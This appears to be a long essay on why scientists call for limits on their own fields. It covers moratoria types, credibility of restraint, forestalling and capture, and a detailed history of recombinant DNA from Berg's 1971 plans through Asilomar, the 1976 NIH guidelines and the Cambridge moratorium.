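# When scientists ask for limits on their own field: recombinant DNA, cryptography, gain-of-function research, mirror life and AI

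## What it means for a field to ask for limits on itself

Scientific self-restriction is a call by researchers for limits on their own field's work. It is rare, but it has a history of more than fifty years. In the 1970s biologists put some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) on hold, and met at the 1975 Asilomar conference to decide how to resume them. Cryptographers have since argued about limits on what they publish. Virologists have fought over gain-of-function research, which includes experiments expected to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Biologists have asked funders not to pay for mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In 2026 employees of AI companies issued a public statement about their own work.

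Such requests seem odd because limits on research usually reduce the rewards researchers get from it. University researchers depend on grants and publications, and researchers at companies often hold shares in their employer too. Someone who asks for a limit is therefore either acting against their own interest or has an interest that outsiders haven't noticed, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

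Restraint happens more often than a simple account of self-interest would predict. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and new technologies, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust". These were mostly decisions by governments, so they are weak evidence about scientists, but they do show how hard it is to establish motives afterwards. Cost, infighting, treaty commitments and fear of harm each played a part in some cases, and Maas warns that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology would never have worked.

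### Who "the field" is

How much people give up by asking for a limit depends on their place in the field. The people who do the restricted work are at the centre, such as the virologist whose experiment stops. Colleagues in nearby disciplines understand the work and share some of its reputation, but they could carry on with their own projects if it ended. The field also includes employers, such as universities and the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Funders and governments count as outsiders here, even when they employ scientists to advise them.

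A field's neighbours can have a great deal of power over it while giving up little themselves. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is an example. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for $1 billion to $10 billion a year in costs, and concludes that climate scientists and activist groups effectively prevented research on it. Once the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. But very few climate scientists had a geoengineering project to lose, and AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows who could have captured those benefits. A neighbour's call for a halt may be entirely sincere, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same call from someone whose laboratory would close.

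### A pause, a code, a grant condition, a law

People often use "moratorium" and "regulation" for quite different things. Suppose some chemists worry that a new reaction gives off a poisonous gas.

The chemists might agree to stop running the reaction for a year, or until someone has measured the gas. This is a voluntary pause, enforced only by the opinion of their colleagues. Their professional society might instead let the work continue but write lasting rules on ventilation and quantities, and expel members who ignore them. This is self-regulation. If the agency that pays for the research puts the same rules into its grants, they become a funding condition. A chemist who breaks them can lose the grant, but they may have no effect on a company spending its own money. A legislature can pass a law that also covers the company and is backed by fines or prison, and the chemists cannot repeal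 it if they change their minds. A national law may also contain a federal override, a clause that displaces state or local rules, which can leave some people with fewer obligations than before.

The word "moratorium" means only that specified work stops for a time, whoever ordered the stop. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) ask three questions about any moratorium: which activities it covers, who adopts it and whom it binds, and what ends it. It may end on a set date, after an outside event or by a vote. They note that a group binding itself can often enforce the agreement only by persuasion, whereas an outside body may control money or the law.

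Pacing and prepublication review are related to moratoria, but neither stops research. Pacing, a term from the AI debate, means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Prepublication review, in which a government agency checks a paper before it is published, restricts what researchers may tell others but not the research itself.

### Three types of moratorium

Herzog and Parson, both environmental law scholars, wanted to know whether a moratorium on geoengineering would do any good. They found almost no general work on moratoria, so they compared twelve past ones, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and sorted them by purpose.

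A risk-management moratorium buys time to study a danger and control it. Its supporters think the harm could be severe, existing controls are inadequate, and continuing makes matters worse. Because the activity is usually spreading fast, one person stopping alone achieves little. In a hypothetical case, marine biologists who have bred a fast-growing plankton agree that nobody will release it at sea until tank studies have shown whether it crowds out wild species. Stopping the tank studies as well would defeat the moratorium's purpose. Herzog and Parson place the moratoria on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in this class.

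A principled-conflict moratorium comes from people who think the activity is wrong in itself. For example, a parliament might suspend all experiments that grow human brain tissue in pigs because most members find the practice abhorrent, however safe it is. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes, and a safety study would not change their minds.

In a bargaining moratorium, parties stop doing something tempting while they negotiate. For example, two teams of archaeologists who claim the same shipwreck might agree not to dive until they have settled who gets which part. Each team agrees because it fears the other will take the best finds during the talks, not because it thinks diving is dangerous or wrong. The parties in all the historical examples of bargaining moratoria were states, but Herzog and Parson see no reason why businesses could not do the same.

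In many real cases, some opponents fear harm and others object on principle. Whaling and human cloning each drew both kinds of opponent, and in such cases reassuring evidence about risk may not resolve the dispute.

Insiders, the people who do the contested work, play a different role in each type of moratorium in this scheme. They are the only parties to a bargaining moratorium, and they may support or even start a risk-management one. Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders will "never" support a principled-conflict moratorium, which is a strong claim given that only one of the twelve cases, fetal research, was purely of this type. The conjecture is also partly circular, because Herzog and Parson treat the involvement of would-be researchers in geoengineering proposals as a sign that principled opposition is not the driving force. And a scientist who comes to think the work immoral will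 often leave, and so stop being an insider.

Insiders may publicly back a risk-management moratorium because they are worried. They may also take the same public step without thinking it necessary, because outsiders are alarmed and a pause would look responsible, calm the public and head off heavier restrictions.

### What makes a promise believable

Economists and international relations scholars commonly judge sincerity by distinguishing "cheap talk" from costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere speaker can make as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would lose too much by doing it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four mechanisms for costly signals, which apply fairly easily to laboratories. A director ties her hands by promising in public to stop, because she would lose face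 by starting again. Destroying a stock of samples is a sunk cost. Paying an outside inspector every year is an instalment cost. A deposit refunded only if the laboratory keeps its word is a reducible cost.

A show of restraint is not credible just because it is costly. Patell and Guest (2026) explain why in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state has even more to gain from a reputation for restraint than a restrained one does, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept.

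Suppose public trust is worth $10 million to a laboratory that then takes every precaution, and $12 million to one that then cuts corners. Either could burn $8 million of equipment to win that trust and still come out ahead, so the public couldn't tell from this which one would be careful. An $8 million deposit that the laboratory forfeits if it cuts corners works better, because the cost falls only on breaking the promise. A careful laboratory gets its deposit back and keeps the full $10 million. One that cuts corners is left with $12 million minus $8 million, or $4 million, so it would do better to take the precautions.

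Patell and Guest also describe two ways in which an honest promise can fail later. In what they call a power shift, the promiser's position improves so much that the old penalty becomes trivial. If cutting corners is one day worth $100 million, the $8 million deposit will not prevent it. In a type shift, the promiser's preferences change, or people with other preferences take over. Patell and Guest are writing about states with overwhelming military power. The problem is less extreme for a university department, but it may be just as extreme for a company whose product has become a hundred times more valuable since it made the promise.

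### Forestalling and capture

A group can also make a promise both sincerely and for strategic reasons. One such reason is forestalling, which means accepting a mild limit to avert a stricter one from outside. For example, the technical director of a home appliance manufacturers' trade association once advised the industry to "move faster than the government".

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how voluntary pollution cuts can head off demands for a stricter law. Firms first choose how much to cut, and consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for more. Suppose a strict law is worth 10 to consumers, and lobbying for it takes time and money worth 4. If the firms do nothing, consumers lobby and end up with 6. If the firms offer a voluntary cut worth 7, consumers don't lobby, because the law would add only 3, less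 than the 4 they would spend to get it.

In this example the consumers finish with 7 instead of 6. In the full model, forestalling also leaves both sides better off than a political fight would, under certain conditions, but it can leave pollution further from the level that would be best for society. Firms forestall only when consumers' organising costs fall in a middle range, because they need not bother if those costs are very high, and buying consumers off may cost too much if they are very low.

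Some evidence supports the model. American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that no regulation then covered fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, and Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the public's response directly, through experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. This makes a scientific moratorium harder to judge, because participation by the whole field is best for safety but probably also most effective at keeping legislators away.

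The optimistic part of the theory needs care when applied to research. Consumers in the model have to learn what pollution does to them, which is part of what makes it hard for them to organise. With a new kind of experiment, the people best able to explain the danger are often the ones proposing the mild limit.

Regulatory capture occurs when those governed by rules shape them to their own advantage. It begins where forestalling has failed or nobody tried it. The usual methods, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), are lobbying, hiring former regulators and influencing the wording of rules. Capture doesn't require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. In AI, large companies are often accused of wanting heavy rules to crush small ones. But the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*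 worried mainly about having no rules, weak rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Both kinds of capture are possible, and a company could pursue one after the other.

### One rule, two laboratories

Two invented laboratories, Northgate and Southfield, illustrate the heavy-rule version. They do the same hazardous research and split $10 million a year in contracts equally. A proposed rule would require anyone doing this work to use a sealed containment suite. Northgate already has one and would need only $1 million a year to bring it up to standard, while Southfield would have to build one. The table shows what each laboratory has left after compliance costs, in millions of dollars a year.

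| | Northgate | Southfield |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 5 |
| Rule, if Southfield's suite costs 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rule, if Southfield's suite would cost 6 | 9 | 0 |

In the middle row, the rule is a sacrifice for both, though a much bigger one for Southfield. In the last row, the rule's wording is the same, but Southfield would lose money by staying, so it closes and Northgate takes all the contracts. Northgate spends $1 million on compliance and gains $5 million of Southfield's business.

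If Northgate's director now campaigns for the rule, a legislator can conclude very little about the director, who may be very worried about leaks but would also profit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that companies have strong incentives to describe a problem in ways that favour the rules they are best placed to meet. They may do so honestly, since people who have spent years building containment suites probably do think that containment is the answer. Northgate's profit also doesn't make the rule a bad one, because the research may need a sealed suite. A legislator can learn more about Southfield's director if she campaigns for the rule, because she would be asking to lose at least $3 million a year.

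Separate groups can also support the same rule, one out of sincerity and the other out of self-interest. Economists call this "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who favoured closing liquor shops on Sundays out of conviction and the bootleggers who favoured it because they sold liquor illegally. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of much AI safety advocacy, casts the safety advocates as the Baptists, so even this critic treats them as sincere.

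### Five questions

In most historical cases we can't know why scientists asked for limits, but there is usually a record of what they did. The answers to five questions about their conduct largely distinguish a credible request from a self-serving one.

1. What did the callers give up? A laboratory whose only machine is broken until spring loses nothing by pausing until spring. The answer has to be in experiments, money, time or standing that the callers would otherwise have had.

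2. Did the limit bind them, or mainly their rivals? This is the Northgate question. It covers limits that start just above the size of the caller's own project, and pauses that would freeze a race while the caller is ahead.

3. Who enforced it? Colleagues can shame, funders can withhold money and courts can punish. A limit without an enforcer may still work in a small field where everyone knows everyone, and it works less well as the field grows or moves into private companies.

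4. Did they still support limits once outsiders would hold the power? Someone who was only forestalling should lose enthusiasm at this point. But refusal is not proof of bad faith. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator could use safety reporting as a cover for surveillance, or punish laboratories that have fallen out of political favour, and a sincere scientist could fear the same. It helps to look at whether those who refused one outside authority were willing to accept another.

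5. Did they keep to it when it began to hurt? Early restraint is often cheap, because the work is not yet worth much and nobody is close to finishing it. The test comes when a competitor pulls ahead or the money grows. Giving up a limit is sometimes right, for instance when research has shown the danger to be small. In that case the evidence should have come before the change of mind, and it should persuade people who had nothing to gain from resuming the work.

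## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976: from a postponed experiment to federal guidelines

In 1971 nobody had yet made recombinant DNA, so nobody was asking for limits on it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join some bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to find out whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, was interested in then putting the joined DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which would copy the DNA as it multiplied.

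Biologists handled both organisms every day, but *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. He feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might get into people's intestines and give them cancer.

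Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he asked other scientists what they thought. At a summer school in Sicily, about eighty people stayed up with him until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* bases this account on Berg's recollections. That autumn he told his co-workers to postpone the *E. coli* step.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the most detailed account of these years. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he took part in some of the events he describes. He treats putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli* as part of Berg's proposed experiment, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg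 never planned to put it into bacteria deliberately. Either way, Berg gave up little, because he kept the rest of the project, and in 1972 his group made the first artificial hybrid DNA. No regulator, journalist or funder was pressing him, so a wish to forestall outside limits can't explain his restraint.

### A vote, a committee and a letter

Berg's method was laborious and needed several enzymes. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that will join to any other DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, of Stanford, soon used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass on. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The combined ring worked when they put it into *E. coli*. Berg later said the new technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

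Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, a body of eminent scientists that advises the US government, to set up a committee. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter as well, which made it much harder for the academy to ignore the request.

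The academy turned to Berg. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids to attempt the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, and he told Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked". In April 1974 he gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

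They did so that July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two classes of experiment:

- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

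They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to join animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. This condition was vague, and in practice the pause lasted until the meeting.

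The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

### What the signatories gave up

Eleven people signed what soon became known as the Berg letter, and several of them were stopping their own work. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, put aside poliovirus studies that used the new technique. Cohen and Boyer had just shown how to move antibiotic resistance between plasmids, and much of the work they might have done next fell into the first class.

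However, Cohen's signature is weaker evidence of concern than it looks. In Fredrickson's account, which he takes from the journalist John Lear, Cohen had asked to join Berg's committee, but Berg turned him down because it was for cancer researchers. The day after the April meeting, Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended. He was afraid that the restrictions would fall mainly on his own field and threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him to sign. This is close to the Northgate problem, with one group of scientists drafting limits on another group's work, although Berg's committee had also restricted tumour-virus experiments.

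The formal pause lasted seven months. Each researcher lost less by pausing with the others than by stopping alone, because scientific credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first, and no one falls behind when everyone stops. The committee had also kept its list of banned experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI.

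For some people the delay lasted much longer, because when the pause ended, most work that joined animal viruses to bacterial DNA could resume only in specially weakened bacteria that did not yet exist. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter and ran Cold Spring Harbor. He remembered a delay of a couple of years in which he thought about regulations instead of science.

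Grace and the National Library of Medicine both describe the moratorium as universally observed. That claim goes back largely to Berg, who had called for the moratorium, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. Some independent evidence supports it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had not signed the call for a moratorium, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. In France, a government research agency imposed a similar pause through its grant reviews, so compliance there was not purely voluntary.

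Breaking the moratorium would also have brought little reward, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and a paper describing a banned experiment would have revealed the violation to the whole field. Biologists of the time did not always keep safety promises, however. Fredrickson notes that when NIH began asking outside researchers to sign an agreement on precautions before it sent them hybrid viruses, a number of those who signed did not honor it. No violation of the moratorium came to light, but some may have gone undetected.

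### The guest list and the agenda

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, including some 60 from outside the United States and a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

Berg had chosen participants who were involved in the research. They understood the experiments, but they also had the most to gain from resuming them. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, thought the organisers should have sought names from organisations concerned with infectious disease, the environment and occupational health. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, was scathing about how few people in the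 room had ever handled dangerous germs. At one session he asked a panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little.

The general public was not represented either. Science for the People, an activist group that included working geneticists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Berg had, however, invited one of the critics who signed it, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come.

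In his opening talk, Baltimore ruled out two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. The organisers felt they had no control over weapons. Baltimore thought questions about altering people were too full of values and politics and would confuse a technical discussion. The possibility of eugenics had been a main worry for Mertz, whose doubts had helped start the debate.

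Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the conference succeeded in large part because it kept to scientific questions, and they are probably right that a wider agenda would have made agreement in four days impossible. But the narrow agenda left out military use, which may have been the more serious danger. After the Soviet Union collapsed, evidence emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer germs. One working group at Asilomar did call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. That treaty bound governments, but it did not settle what molecular biologists should do about military uses of their own technique.

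### How the participants reached agreement

Three working groups had each drafted recommendations for one branch of the field. The plasmid group proposed a long, strict classification of experiments, which irritated much of the audience. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinner in genetics, warned that recommendations like these might become law. Watson called for ending the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The virus group thought that existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented and asked that nobody join animal-virus DNA to other DNA until safer carriers were available.

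Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed at the time that some people thought their own experiments were safe but other people's might not be. Pollack described a "shade" that comes over one's eyes when a problem touches one's own work, and admitted that he would probably have explained away his objection to Berg's experiment if it had threatened his own work. Grace considers the innocent explanation that scientists know more about their own experiments, but she doubts it because discussion among experts should then have settled the matter quickly.

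The working groups' reports fit this pattern only partly. The virologists did ask for light controls on viruses, which many others at the meeting feared most. But the plasmid group, whose members worked on bacteria and plasmids and included Cohen, wrote the strictest of the three reports. The group on higher organisms included David Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter and was cloning fruit-fly DNA. It put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random pieces of an organism's DNA into bacteria without knowing what the pieces contain, in its highest hazard class.

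The participants were still far from agreement by the third evening, when a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg to ask for a place on the programme, explained that anyone hurt by an experiment could sue for negligence, or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The Department of Labor might claim authority over laboratories as workplaces. If the scientists went home and said that the risks were unknown, they and their universities would still be legally exposed. Some of the audience "blanched", Berg recalled. The lawyers told Watson that an accident could close Cold Spring Harbor.

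Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, said that weighing the risks against the benefits was a decision for society and that the people in the room were not competent to make it. The scientists seem to have taken Dworkin's warning more seriously than Capron's argument. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

Fear of legislation had the same effect. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist and one of the organisers, repeatedly warned that if scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them as self-serving and the government would step in. Boyer, by contrast, thought it looked self-serving for scientists to regulate themselves to keep the government out. A year later Singer wrote that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because a law would be too rigid. Preventing legislation was certainly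 one motive at Asilomar. It explains the Berg letter much less well, because the letter did more than anything else to alarm the outsiders whose interference scientists later feared.

The organisers spent the night writing a statement. They had decided not to allow a vote, because they expected to lose. The next morning Brenner asked anyway for a show of hands on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. The participants then argued over details until lunch, when Berg asked them to approve the whole document as a provisional statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and Lederberg.

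These three had different objections. Watson by now opposed any restrictions, Lederberg had said he feared that recommendations would become law, and Cohen protested that he could not vote for a text whose final wording he hadn't seen. He had a point, since the organisers edited the statement after the vote and some participants were unhappy with the changes.

There was less agreement at the meeting than the vote of about 150 to five suggests. Cohen later compared the meeting to a steamroller and said people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. Anderson, who despised much of the proceedings, voted in favour because he had not had time to think the issues through. But both men were recalling a result they disliked, and the organisers had been so unsure of their support that they tried to avoid a vote.

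### Matching the containment to the danger

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that the effectiveness of containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It proposed starting with strict standards and changing them as evidence came in.

Researchers can contain an organism physically or biologically. Physical containment keeps it inside the laboratory with gloves, filtered cabinets, airlocks and good habits. Biological containment uses an organism too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Brenner energetically promoted biological containment at Asilomar, and it did much to break the deadlock because it gave researchers who wanted to resume work something useful to do in the meantime.

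For example, a scientist could put random pieces of frog DNA into bacteria under the statement's "low risk" precautions, using the safest bacteria and carriers then available. These precautions included a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, which was still common. The same experiment with monkey DNA required "moderate risk" precautions, because monkey DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. These included gloves, a laboratory kept at low air pressure so that air flows in and not out, and bacteria proven unable to thrive outside the laboratory. The statement ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous germs.

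On 28 February, the day after the vote, the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It spent over a year turning them into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) emphasised in its announcement.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how the rules worked. The committee defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks where workers showered on the way out. For experiments in *E. coli*, it added three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, which does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain altered so that no more than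 about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals. The guidelines assigned each permitted *E. coli* experiment both a physical and a biological level.

Using both meant that one could compensate if the other failed. Suppose that a laboratory's physical barriers let out one bacterium in a million, and that one escaped bacterium in 100 million survives. If the two failures are independent, only one bacterium in 100 trillion both escapes and survives. The assumption of independence is the weak part of this calculation. For example, a technician who confuses two flasks may carry an ordinary, healthy strain into a laboratory whose precautions were designed for a weakened one.

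Six classes of work remained prohibited, including experiments with the more dangerous disease organisms or with genes for powerful toxins, and any deliberate release of organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment. Weakened strains became available slowly. By January 1977 NIH had certified as EK2 systems only one altered strain of *E. coli*, for use with either of two plasmids, and one altered virus. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

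### Rules attached to grants

Scientists largely wrote the guidelines. In July 1976 the advisory committee's fourteen members included Hogness, Curtiss and Waclaw Szybalski, and only one member was a professor of public affairs. Szybalski remembered voting against the Asilomar statement. Fredrickson also held a public hearing and took advice from a second committee, with members from law, ethics and consumer affairs. Scientists had begun by regulating themselves, but following the guidelines was now a condition of funding.

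NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. They were not law, but NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, and a university that broke them could lose its NIH money. NIH at first asked each institution to sign a memorandum agreeing to comply, so that breaking the guidelines would also mean breaking a contract. This gave university administrators their own reason to monitor their laboratories. A researcher who ignored the guidelines would also have had to face the panel of scientists that judged applications to renew NIH grants.

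The original guidelines left an obvious gap because they bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) observed. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, but companies were still not covered. Companies appear to have followed the guidelines anyway, which Grace attributes to social pressure, strong incentives to comply and having more money than universities to spend on safety. Relying on voluntary compliance may have been reasonable in 1976, when few companies were doing the work, but the guidelines could not be enforced against them, and Congress was soon fighting over whether to bind everyone by law.

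### Did Asilomar succeed?

The dangerous organisms scientists had feared never appeared. Thirty years after the conference, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Critics such as Watson took this safety record to show that the whole exercise had been a mistake.

Grace first asks whether the warnings were accurate, and concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. But the people who gave them had not predicted a disaster. Berg told her that most of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though none of them would have called it zero. Precautions against a disaster that has one chance in a hundred of happening will look unnecessary 99 times out of a hundred, but they may still be worth taking.

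It is harder to say whether the scientists should have known better in 1975. Bernard Davis of Harvard had made an argument to Berg in September 1974 that has held up well. He wrote that bacteria in nature are always picking up foreign DNA, so if the laboratory's combinations had any advantage in the wild, they would already be common there. Grace leaves the question open but tentatively sides with the majority, who thought the concern worth acting on. I would give that majority less weight, because fear of lawsuits and legislation had a lot to do with the vote. But Davis's argument was general reasoning without much data behind it, and it was less reassuring for laboratory workers, who he agreed might be infected.

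Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, depending on what the danger was. If an organism escapes about once a month, procedures that halve the rate would halve the problem if it causes stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if it can destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than people believed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that his group later found that disabled strains could live on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open nearby, as might happen in a gut or a sewer.

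The clearest benefit of the guidelines was that they incidentally forced biochemists to learn safer ways of handling germs. Many had entered the field with no such training, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pouring gallons of live culture down the drain. The safer habits also helped with natural germs that really were dangerous. Grace counts a possible harm as well, since worry about artificial organisms may have drawn attention away from natural ones as weapons. She does not estimate how much harm the delay to research did.

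Much of her evidence about what worked comes from Berg and Baltimore, who organised the conference and had reason to think well of it. Fredrickson, another interested party, proposed a fair rule for judging it, which is to ignore both the enormous benefits that followed and the fact that the hazards never appeared, because nobody at Asilomar could have known about either. By that rule, the decision to pause and then resume with precautions that could be relaxed looks sensible.

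How the participants would have responded to worse news is much less certain. Many experiments were not yet at the strictest level of containment, so they could have moved those up a level. Closing down a large part of the field would have been harder. Some of them believed that nobody should ever restrict scientific inquiry, and many wanted to get back to work. Grace doubts that moderate but inconclusive signs of danger would have stopped them.

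## Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982: the same scientists oppose a law

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised debate on whether to ban all recombinant DNA research. A ban would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT, the science journalist Victor McElheny recalls in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest containment level, in its biology building.

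The council had nearly missed the plan. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard announced a public meeting about it in a local newspaper's classified advertisements and called the project a renovation, without mentioning recombinant DNA. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe, and one said he would move his office if the university built it. Worried scientists invited a councillor to a university meeting, and in June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

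Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard because commuters were taking the city's parking spaces. He also asked, reasonably, why the experiments could not go to a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country. He treated the hazard as a matter of public health, while the scientists at Asilomar had treated it as something for researchers to manage inside their laboratories. Massachusetts towns had long had broad powers to stop anything that might make their residents ill.

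The council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by four months. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Park and Thacher write in *Dealing With Experts* (1977) that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. Park and Thacher belonged to Science for the People, the activist group whose open letter the Asilomar conference had not formally discussed.

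The council also set up a review board of residents with no stake in the research. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, a businessman and two doctors, and they heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, such as monitoring for escaped organisms and a citywide biohazards committee. The council agreed in February.

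This decision is fairly good evidence that the NIH approach was reasonable, because the board's members had nothing to gain from the experiments and did not simply take the scientists' word for it. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board, wrote that many of the assurances they heard relied on analogy and on extravagant extrapolation from little data.

*Red Tape and DNA*, an article by Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, says many Harvard professors bitterly resented the delay. Nobody had fallen behind during the 1974 pause because everyone stopped together, but this time Harvard's competitors in California carried on. In the spring of 1977 the Californians made a discovery that workers in one Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves.

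### The laboratories that NIH did not pay for

The guidelines were a condition of federal grants, so drug companies and professors doing experiments with company money could ignore them. In 1977 Herbert Boyer's university laboratory in San Francisco got bacteria to make somatostatin, a small hormone. No agreement about the guidelines went to NIH, because the work was under contract to Genentech, which Boyer had helped found the year before.

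Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford in July 1976 to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies then looked for existing powers to do this. It concluded that only a new law could bind every laboratory in the country, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, NIH's director. The Cambridge board had also asked for federal rules that covered industry.

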